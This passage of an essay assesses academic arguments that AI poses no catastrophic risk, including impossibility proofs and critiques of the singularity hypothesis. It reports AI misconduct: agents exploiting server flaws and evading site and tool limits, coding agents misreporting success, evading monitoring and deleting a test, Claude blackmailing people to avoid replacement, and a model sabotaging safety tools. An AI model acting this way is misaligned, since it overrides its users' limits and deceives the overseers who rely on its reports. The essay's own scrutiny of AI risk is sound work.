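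One of the study's authors replied that the paper was about hidden dangers. The results gave no reason to believe that models plan or reason independently of what their prompts explicitly require. Any task an LLM proved able to solve would also depend on its prompt, so the ability would not really be emergent. When a report came up that an LLM had deceived its users under pressure, the author attributed the behavior to careful prompting rather than an attempt to deceive. The commenter agreed that models would not "wake up" by themselves.

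The author's reply doesn't answer the objection, which was about how capable models might become. A machine that needs a prompt can still be very capable, and someone can prompt it to do harm. The reply also makes the theory hard to test. People prompt every LLM they use, so if abilities that depend on a prompt never count as emergent, hardly any performance could be evidence against the claim that LLMs lack emergent reasoning. A referee could have asked the team what result would change their minds.

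### The forecasts two years later

Bath's forecast about complex reasoning was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* says that LLMs "used to" perform poorly at reasoning and that an in-context learning method greatly improved their performance. The commenter was therefore right to expect large gains from prompting. Developers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models to reason at length before answering.

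Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argued in 2025 that even these newer models only extrapolate from their training data, guided by the prompt. Much of their evidence came from older systems. In one experiment, people solved 78% of block-stacking puzzles, while GPT-4 solved 35.6%. When the experimenters replaced the names of the blocks and moves with unrelated words, GPT-4's score fell to zero unless they gave it an example. The 2025 paper also states that such weaknesses persisted in two of the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

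Lu and colleagues doubted only that size alone would produce reasoning, and developers changed the training as well as the size. This is a fair defence of their narrower forecast, but it doesn't justify taking Bath's announcement as reassurance, because nobody had promised to keep the training the same.

The evidence on predictability is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents from six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six behaved better in real use than in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. It is reassuring that the agents did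 better in real use, but an inherently predictable system would not surprise its own developer in this way.

The forecast about control matters most for existential risk, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) bears on it directly. The company disclosed in October 2026 that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to American government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data, and evaded the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says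 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The cases count against step 4 of the argument. A prompt sets a task, but the agent chooses how to do it and may do something the user would have forbidden. In one of the more serious earlier incidents, Anthropic found that a model still took offensive actions after researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real. Anthropic has also published case studies from 2026 in which models acted against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model.

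Such cases could be rare, so a rate is more informative. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent reported converting a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. These failures are far from a threat to humanity, and most sessions had neither problem. But at that rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would get about 200 severe cases of each kind daily.

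The theory that LLMs extrapolate from training data may be largely right, but that would not show that LLMs are safe. In experiments, Claude blackmailed people to avoid being replaced. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The company says newer models no longer do it. If so, the fix supports Gurevych's view that people can control how LLMs learn, but the original behaviour was still an extrapolation nobody wanted.

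Later training can have unintended effects too. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to.

None of this shows that the LLMs of 2024 could have ended humanity, and Bath may well have been right about those models. A year later, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reached a fairly similar view of Anthropic's models, putting the risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". They worked for Anthropic, but they limited the claim to models in use in the summer of 2025, and the company released the report with a review by METR, an outside evaluator.

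Tayyar Madabushi has since narrowed his position somewhat. In the abstract of the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors still call the abilities of LLMs predictable and controllable, and write that fears of uncontrollable agency "are allayed". In the final paragraph, they exclude agents and future methods from their account and add that "we do not claim that all future AI poses no threat". This is uptake in Longino's sense if they were responding to critics, though they do not say they were. Excluding agents is also a large concession, since nearly all the misbehaviour reported in 2026 came from agents. Bath's website still describes LLMs as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

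## Two proofs that human-level AI is impossible, and their critics

A valid proof that human-level AI is impossible would be a stronger reason to dismiss catastrophic AI risk than the Bath team's experiments, because it would also cover models nobody has built yet. Two groups say they have such a proof. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five co-authors argue from the theory of computation. Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue from the nature of complex systems. Critics have answered both groups in academic journals.

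### The AI-by-Learning theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they formally prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI built in the near future is "at best" a decoy. Their concern is not catastrophic risk but cognitive science, where they think such decoys distort how researchers understand the mind. If they are right, though, the standard argument for catastrophic risk fails at its first step, which is that developers build AGI.

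A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the input. Suppose one method takes n² steps on an input of size n and another takes 2ⁿ. For n = 100, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second takes about 10³⁰, which would take a computer that does a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. Faster hardware barely helps with the second method, because adding one to n doubles its work.

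The theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under highly idealised conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D of pairs, each made up of a situation s and a behaviour b. The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, that satisfies this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s contains the ones that people might display in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction is the probability of doing so by luck, and ε(n) is the margin by which the first probability has to exceed the second. Ingenia's method only has to work with some probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster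 than some fixed power of 1/n.

Suppose that in each situation, ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like. A program that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that succeeds 1.1% of the time could pass. If even that small improvement over chance is intractable, a convincing imitation of a person looks hopeless.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove it by reduction, showing that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in a 2022 paper. In Perfect-vs-Chance, you can draw random pairs, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to say which.

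If Ingenia had a fast method, you could use it like this:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human-like behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so luck succeeds half the time.
2. Let the method produce a program from the examples.
3. Test the program on new examples. If n = 100 and the required margin is 1/n, a passing program gets about 51,000 labels right out of 100,000. Guessing gets about 50,000, give or take a few hundred.
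4. If the program clearly beats the coin, a perfect program exists. If it still doesn't after many attempts, no short program can do better than chance.

A fast method for Ingenia would give a fast solution to a problem that has none, so no such method can exist. The conclusion also depends on an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven claim that solutions to some problems are much harder to find than to check.

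### Two meanings of D

The problem is in the first step. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D describes what people do in the situations they meet. In the appendix, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample in feasible time, and the method has to work "regardless of the distribution". But Ingenia only set out to learn human behaviour. The method might do that well and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people, so failing on them doesn't show that it can't learn human behaviour.

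Human behaviour has structure that a learner can use. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. An arbitrary distribution might not have usable structure, because its labels could come from a cryptographic hash function, which engineers design to be practically impossible to reverse. The proof roughly shows that no learner can learn every possible distribution, which doesn't mean that no learner can learn human behaviour.

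Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, accepts that the proof works if D is arbitrary. In that case, the proof shows that some patterns are too hard to learn from examples even though an efficient program could produce them. Specialists have known this, roughly speaking, since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy tests the proof without using complexity theory. The proof uses no facts about people, so its mathematics stays the same if you replace "human behaviour" with "the right label for a photograph". It would then follow that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, but a neural network did so in 2012. Guerzhoy adds the even easier task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. A beginner could program that, but the same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn.

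A defender could reply that labelling photographs is a narrow skill, whereas people cope with almost every kind of situation. The difference is real, but the proof does not rely on it. An intractability result usually concerns the hardest cases of a general problem, so you need a separate argument to show that the case you care about is one of them. For example, Sudoku on ever larger grids is intractable if P ≠ NP, but people can still solve the 9×9 puzzles in newspapers.

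### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, but he thinks anyone who tries to repair their proof will face serious barriers.

Anyone repairing the proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, because the proof cannot otherwise connect Perfect-vs-Chance to people. D includes only distributions that a computer can feasibly sample, and both the paper and van Rooij, on social media, suggest that this restriction matters. It is far too loose to define human-like behaviour, because a computer can easily sample gibberish that no human would produce.

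Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a hash function. People can follow the steps of complicated algorithms, so perhaps such a part exists. But their working memories are small, so they usually need pen and paper, and a learner can see the intermediate steps if the data include their notes. Without the notes, the task becomes artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. The training data may also contain ready-made computer code for many of these algorithms.

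A full proof would probably also have to address inductive bias, the assumptions a learning system starts with. No system is best at learning every pattern, but a system can suit a particular kind of data very well, as convolutional neural networks suit photographs. Nobody has proved that a bias this well suited to human behaviour cannot exist, though perhaps nobody will ever find one.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that their idealised conditions give a reliable lower bound, meaning that the real task must be at least as hard as Ingenia's. The bound fails because, although some of these conditions make Ingenia's task easier, another makes it harder by requiring a method that works for any distribution.

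Even without this flaw, the theorem would cover only learning from examples of human behaviour, while the headline claim covers any way of creating human-level AI. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which can reward results that no person would have produced.

### From preprint to published comment

The claim had circulated for about three years by the time a journal published Guerzhoy's objection to it. Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, quoted the claim in August 2023 in a note with the same title as the paper, *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. Van Rooij and colleagues last edited their preprint in June 2024, and the refereed journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published the paper online on 27 September. Guerzhoy posted his comment as a preprint that November, and the same journal published it in 2026.

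Bath made its boldest claim about existential threats in a press release, which the referees never saw. Van Rooij and colleagues made theirs in the abstract, where the referees could review it, and they let it through. One reader then found the gap and the journal printed his objection, which is how published exchange is supposed to correct what referees miss.

The criticism has had little uptake so far. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. In 2026 van Rooij and her co-author Olivia Guest published an article warning psychologists about AI, which Radboud University publicised. They write that the 2024 paper "showed" the result, and their main text does not mention Guerzhoy, whose preprint had been public for more than a year. They also write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. Even a sound version of the theorem could not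 support that claim, because it would describe how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, not how long the work takes at any particular size.

In the preprint of the psychology article, van Rooij wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition. The printed version is slightly more careful, saying that they cannot "realistically" do so in a reliable, domain-general way. This weaker claim still does not answer the objection about D.

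Van Rooij and colleagues still deserve credit for writing a proof that others can check, as Guerzhoy (2026) himself says in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a workshop paper at a machine learning conference. He sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they involve, and finds that many concern what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data. One is LeCun's argument that AI needs a model of the world. A large enough network could probably represent such a model, so the argument depends on whether the network can learn one from text. LeCun has not stated his argument as a theorem, so nobody can check it line by line for an error.

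Guerzhoy also argues, more speculatively, that a physical process on Earth produced people who use language, so if no physical process could feasibly do that, either P = NP or something astronomically unlikely happened here. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human-level language is intractable by any route, but it is less effective against the theorem about Ingenia, because evolution did not work by studying examples of human behaviour.

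### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith aim directly at fear of AI. Routledge published their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022, with the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument in detail, and its core is two premises:

1. To engineer a machine with human-level intelligence, you need a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of the human brain and mind.
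2. The brain is a complex system, and it is mathematically impossible to build such a model of a complex system.

It follows that AGI is impossible, and so is superintelligence. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if it exchanges energy with its surroundings, evolves, and has parts that affect one another in ways that depend on context. A nuclear reactor in normal operation is only complicated, in their terms, because equations capture what it does well enough for engineers to control it. Conversation is one of their examples of a complex system. The right length for a pause depends on the setting, such as a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the other person's social standing, and on whether that person has just looked at their phone. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no set of training data could cover all this.

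### The *Cosmos + Taxis* symposium

In 2024 the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* devoted an issue to the book, with papers and reviews by more than eighteen authors, according to the University at Buffalo's *Cosmos+Taxis publishes symposium on the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith*. Philosophers had earlier held a similar symposium on an article by David Chalmers. The journal focuses mostly on the liberal political tradition, so it is an unusual place to test a claim about mathematics. But one contributor, William Rapaport, is an AI researcher, and he thanks an anonymous referee, which suggests that his contribution was peer reviewed.

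Rapaport, who is also at Buffalo, distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". Landgrebe and Smith say they mean mathematical impossibility, and give the halting problem as an example. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no proof like that in the book, only statements that no *known* type of mathematics works for complex systems, and an appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that a suitable revolution in mathematics would come. Such doubts don't prove that the revolution is impossible, since hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

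Rapaport also asks why the model has to be so good. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers crash, and a car that crashed less often would be an improvement. People also miss puns and sometimes react badly in emergencies. He compares the book to an argument that you can't reach the Moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

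Rapaport's points do not show that AGI is possible, since mathematicians may never find better methods and an imperfect model may be useless. But Landgrebe and Smith claimed that AGI is impossible, so he only has to show that they left possibilities open.

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland called the book "important and brilliant" and agreed that computers will never have general intelligence. But in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024), he rejected the conclusion in the book's title. He questioned whether ruling the world takes general intelligence, and said recent politics does not suggest that it does. His main worry was that people who rely on machines lose their own skills. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course after its GPS antenna came loose. The officers trusted the display for about thirty hours, until the ship ran onto a sandbank.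 Fjelland proposed correcting the book by changing its title and removing the subtitle and the last page.

### The authors' reply

Landgrebe and Smith replied to each contributor in the same issue. They told Rapaport that perfection played no part in their argument and that he had used the word, in some form, 33 times. They said they were arguing that human mathematics cannot model any complex system, including a parrot that handles a new situation without trial and error. They attributed this limit to the foundations of human mathematical skills, which they considered almost certainly biological.

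In that reply, Landgrebe and Smith concede more than they seem to. A limit set by human biology is a limit on what people can work out, which Rapaport had accused them of confusing with mathematical impossibility. They could still be right that such a limit exists, but they would need evidence from psychology or the history of mathematics, and they could no longer compare their result to the halting problem.

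They agreed with Fjelland that technology can make its users more stupid, but said their book was about whether people can create intelligence. This explains why they left the subject out, but it does not justify promising readers safety from machines in the title and subtitle. Both are unchanged in the second edition, published in 2025.

Another contributor, Jonathan Simon, suggested that computers might outperform people at many tasks that bring power, whatever the limits on their intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith answered that seeking power requires a will, which computers can never have. But Russell's coffee robot disables the human without having a will in their sense, and the Claude agents that worked around restrictions on real websites didn't need one either.

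By Longino's standard, the symposium did better than the argument on LeCun's Facebook page, because an editor gave the critics space and Landgrebe and Smith replied on the record. But they kept their conclusions without meeting the objections on the two points that matter most for risk: whether the impossibility is mathematical and whether it would make people safe.

### The 2026 version

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base their case on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one example for long enough gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together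 multiply their money by 0.9, so they lose about 5% of it a round. After a hundred rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while the typical one has 52 cents.

A machine learning system reduces its average error on past data. Theory guarantees that it will do well on future data only if those data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that because human life is not ergodic, the distribution keeps changing and no amount of training can prepare a machine for it.

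Losing a guarantee is a reasonable worry, especially in a system that people rely on for safety, but it does not prove that the system will fail, because systems can work without one. The gamble is non-ergodic and can be modeled in two lines of arithmetic, so non-ergodicity alone cannot make a process impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are not like this simple example, but their argument must then depend on some other property of those systems.

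They also consider the objection that the brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle simulate. They accept that the mind is physical, but reply that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting conditions for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. That is a strong objection to copying a particular brain atom by atom, but AI developers do not try to do that.

Landgrebe and Smith are more careful about test scores. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from a popular programming test, which found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and evidence that models had seen some of the answers in training. They say outright that bad tests do not prove AGI impossible. They also make the testable prediction that, on new problems kept out of the training data, machines "will not be able to cope" with text sequences they have not seen before.

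### What AI proved in 2026

The paper is dated 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, called the day of the release one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her.

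In November he covered three more results in posts titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* and *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. He was using "stochastic parrots", a sceptics' name for language models, as a joke.

| Result | Date in 2026 | Released by | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | 6 October | OpenAI | For many optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than a standard method gives are intractable, if P ≠ NP |
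| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | 20 November | Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic's models | Settles where a family of functions linked to prime numbers can equal zero |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | Anthropic, then OpenAI on the same day | A certain quantity computed from a grid of numbers needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications |
| Matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | 24 November | OpenAI | The work of multiplying two n × n grids of numbers grows roughly as n to the power 2.25 |

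These results don't refute the theorem in van Rooij and colleagues' appendix, because success in mathematics doesn't show that a machine can learn from arbitrary data. They don't refute the headline claim either, since a system could prove the Riemann Hypothesis and still not behave like a person in ordinary social situations. But calling these systems "decoys" offers little reassurance when they have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

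They also illustrate Guerzhoy's point about hardest cases. Finding a proof of limited length is intractable in general if P ≠ NP, yet AI found these particular proofs. AI may yet prove one of the assumptions behind the theorem about AI's limits. Aaronson notes that mathematicians have regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

Some of the AI proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. The Lean version of the Riemann Hypothesis proof runs to 17.4 million lines. Lean would not have caught van Rooij and colleagues' mistake, because their appendix proves a true theorem about arbitrary distributions. The mistake is in the English sentence that applies the theorem to people, which only a reader can check.

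The results are much stronger evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction. A proof of an open conjecture is a sequence of text that is not in the training data, because nobody has written one. Aaronson reports that Moshkovitz found OpenAI's proof bewildering to read but also said that it introduced a completely new construction. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics, unlike a playground or a conversation, is a closed world with fixed rules. In 2024 they made a similar point about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, saying that it was more capable than people but not more intelligent. This answer preserves their thesis about intelligence, but it means that a machine can lack intelligence in their sense and still be better than people at very difficult work.

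### From impossibility to safety

A sound proof that AGI is impossible would rule out Bostrom's superintelligence scenario, so a reasonable person would lower their estimate of the danger.

But machines do not have to resemble people or match them at everything to cause a catastrophe. The drug-design system that Urbina and colleagues turned to designing chemical weapons was useless outside chemistry. Rapaport similarly remarks in passing that an AGI might rule the world even if it failed to understand a pun.

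Intractability doesn't make AI weak, either. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that critics who expect AI to be held back by steep growth in the computation needed overlook how much a small advantage in intelligence can matter. People face the same intractable problems as machines, and in a contest you only have to do better than your opponent. Chess on ever larger boards is intractable, but computers beat every human champion at the ordinary game without solving it.

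In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted it as a reason to panic if AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and if AI solved major mathematical problems. He wrote in September that these things had happened. This is his own recollection, and mathematical ability is not evidence of hostile goals. But none of these things requires a human-like mind, so neither proof would have ruled them out. An impossibility proof would support a dismissal only if it showed that no machine could have enough of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, to cause a catastrophe, and neither group has attempted such a proof.

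## Doubts about runaway self-improvement in philosophy journals

Van Rooij and colleagues, like Landgrebe and Smith, rejected the first step of the argument for catastrophic risk by denying that anyone can build human-level AI. Other academic critics accept that step but dispute the next one. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than people at all such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good expected an "intelligence explosion". The singularity hypothesis is the claim that this self-improvement will be fast and go very far. It matters because a machine that overtakes people within weeks would leave them hardly any time to notice that it has the wrong goal.

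### The symposium on Chalmers's article

David Chalmers (2010), a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, analysed Good's idea at length in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He argued in three steps:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If so, there will be AI above human level soon after.
3. If so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest people as they are beyond a mouse.

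Each step depends on there being no obstacle, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers set generous deadlines, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Bostrom later argued that the last stage would very probably take between minutes and a few years.

The journal then asked for criticism. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls planning the project with Chalmers at a conference on consciousness. As guest editor, Awret took both invited and submitted commentaries, and the 26 contributions filled two issues in 2012. In *The Singularity*, his published reply, Chalmers counted about four that thought a singularity likely, eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected the idea wholeheartedly. He had numbered his premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion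 would have to say which premise was false, but only three of the seven that rejected the idea discussed his arguments in detail.

One of the three was the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had already commented on the article before it came out. His main objection was that endless improvement need not add up to much. If each generation of AI improves on the last by a smaller and smaller amount, the total can approach a ceiling, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never gets past 2. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series because they require every generation to beat the previous one by at least some fixed amount. This resolves the logical objection but, as Chalmers acknowledged, moves the dispute to the third premise, since someone can still doubt that every generation will improve by that amount.

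McDermott also argued that every method of improving AI eventually reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that a method only had to take AI from human level to slightly above it, after which the cleverer systems would find new methods. He also gave a good reply that does not require an intelligence explosion. Even if software stopped improving just above human level, a fast enough machine might do in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

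McDermott also thought that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved attention more than the singularity did, the same distraction argument that *Nature*'s editorial made eleven years later. Chalmers answered McDermott that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it, while millions could go on thinking about the environment.

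Selmer Bringsjord, another outright sceptic, argued from the theory of computation. A simple abstract device called a Turing machine can work out anything an ordinary computer can. Bringsjord held that a system within this limit can never create one beyond it, so ordinary AI can never lead to vastly superhuman AI. He also argued that human minds already exceed the limit, so AI cannot even match them.

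Chalmers replied that intelligence varies enormously among systems within the limit. If people are within it, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near the top. He saw little reason to think human minds exceed the limit. If they do, some natural process in the brain makes it possible, and engineers might build that process into a machine. Chalmers's argument is the stronger one. A beginner at chess and a world champion both fit within Bringsjord's limit, so the limit does little to predict who would win. As with van Rooij's theorem, the weak point is the step from the mathematics to intelligence.

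Commentators gave the least scrutiny to the most important premise in Chalmers's argument, the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and his third step depends on it. Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. According to Awret, Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, argued that design ability might show diminishing returns, but Chalmers addressed two other points in his reply to Aleksander.

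### Walsh's article in *AI Magazine*

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, remarked that the idea of a singularity had received more debate outside mainstream AI research than within it. *AI Magazine*, which AAAI sends to all its members, published the article in 2017. The magazine was opening up to such subjects at the time. Its departing editor-in-chief, Goel, noted in the editorial *Rethinking AI magazine again* (2021) that most issues since the winter of 2017 had carried at least one article on AI and society.

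Walsh accepts that machines will surpass people, and predicted that they would do so in 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that they will then improve themselves at a runaway pace. Some of his six arguments are about speed and limits. He argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, and that no increase in computing power will solve a problem that is unsolvable in principle. He also sees no reason why human intelligence, one point on a scale that starts with cockroaches, should be the tipping point for runaway improvement.

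One of the strongest arguments, in his view, is that getting better at a task differs from getting better at learning. Deep learning had recently transformed speech recognition, but recognising speech did nothing to improve deep learning, because people had improved the algorithms by hand. People find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners, and average IQ scores have risen only slowly over a century.

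It is unclear whether referees checked any of this. According to AI Magazine's *About the Journal*, the magazine selects articles for their appeal to a broad readership and has them professionally copyedited. The page does not mention referees, though the editors may have consulted some anyway. Two sceptical articles from the same year show how hard it can be to tell whether an article was refereed. *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017) and *AI Dangers* (Dubhashi and Lappin, 2017) ran back to back in one issue of *Communications of the ACM*. The University of Edinburgh's repository labels its copy of Bundy's article "Peer reviewed version", while Dubhashi's university files the other as "Other text in scientific journal".

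In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) answered Walsh's six arguments one by one. He reached similar conclusions but gave more weight to the possibility that a singularity will happen. Walsh had called a singularity improbable rather than impossible, so the two disagree mainly about how likely it is. A refereed version of Yampolskiy's paper also exists. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) judged Walsh's arguments far from conclusive.

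### How much one number matters

Most of this disagreement comes down to how far each gain in intelligence helps with the next. Suppose that a machine's intelligence, I, grows like this:

dI/dt = cI^r

The left side is the rate of growth, c sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly the rate depends on the intelligence already reached. In the table, I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers.

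| r | Effect of doubling I on its growth | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Less than doubles it | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 | 4 |
| 1 | Doubles it | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | More than doubles it | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | 400 | No limit |

Growth is exponential when r is 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a fixed date. Real machines would hit some obstacle first, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects otherwise. Defenders of hyperbolic models claim only that the models might fit for a while, and even a short period could cover a huge range of abilities.

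In the fifth year, the three machines are within 15% of one another, and nobody can measure intelligence that precisely. A few years of steady or fast progress are therefore poor evidence of whether an explosion will happen.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect explosive growth from AI self-improvement. The paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, a refereed journal.

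He defines the singularity hypothesis as three claims: the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow, the growth will accelerate over a sustained period, and it will continue until it causes a break in human history. By then, machines would be several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person and would control humanity's fate. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level.

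The argument depends on growth being sustained. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Fast growth also tends to stop. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the past growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but the population in 2026 is about eight billion.

His first reason for doubt is that the hypothesis is extraordinary, so people should give it a low probability until its defenders provide extraordinary evidence. This is fair to ask of anyone who confidently predicts an intelligence explosion. But a low probability can still be too high to ignore, and by Price's airline standard, even a 1% chance of losing control of the world would be far too high.

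The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip (Moore's law), but their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever works on it.

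However, AI could also increase the number of fishermen. Ord shows how this works in a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the growth model dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of people, growth slows to less than exponential. Suppose instead that A is the efficiency of AI systems that do research as well as people. Research labour then grows with A, because more efficient systems let you run more copies on the same computers, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.8, growth explodes when β is 0.5, which makes the exponent 1.3, but not when β is 1, which makes it 0.8. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero, but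 to rule out an explosion in this model he would need to show that β is at least as large as λ.

Thorstad's third reason, bottlenecks, is harder to answer. The slowest necessary part of a process limits its overall speed. However much you speed up nine-tenths of a computation, the whole becomes at most ten times faster if the rest doesn't change. Improving AI also takes mines, power stations and chip factories, and nobody can make all of those thousands of times faster overnight. This is strong evidence against an explosion that lasts days, but much weaker evidence that people would be safe, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into about a year.

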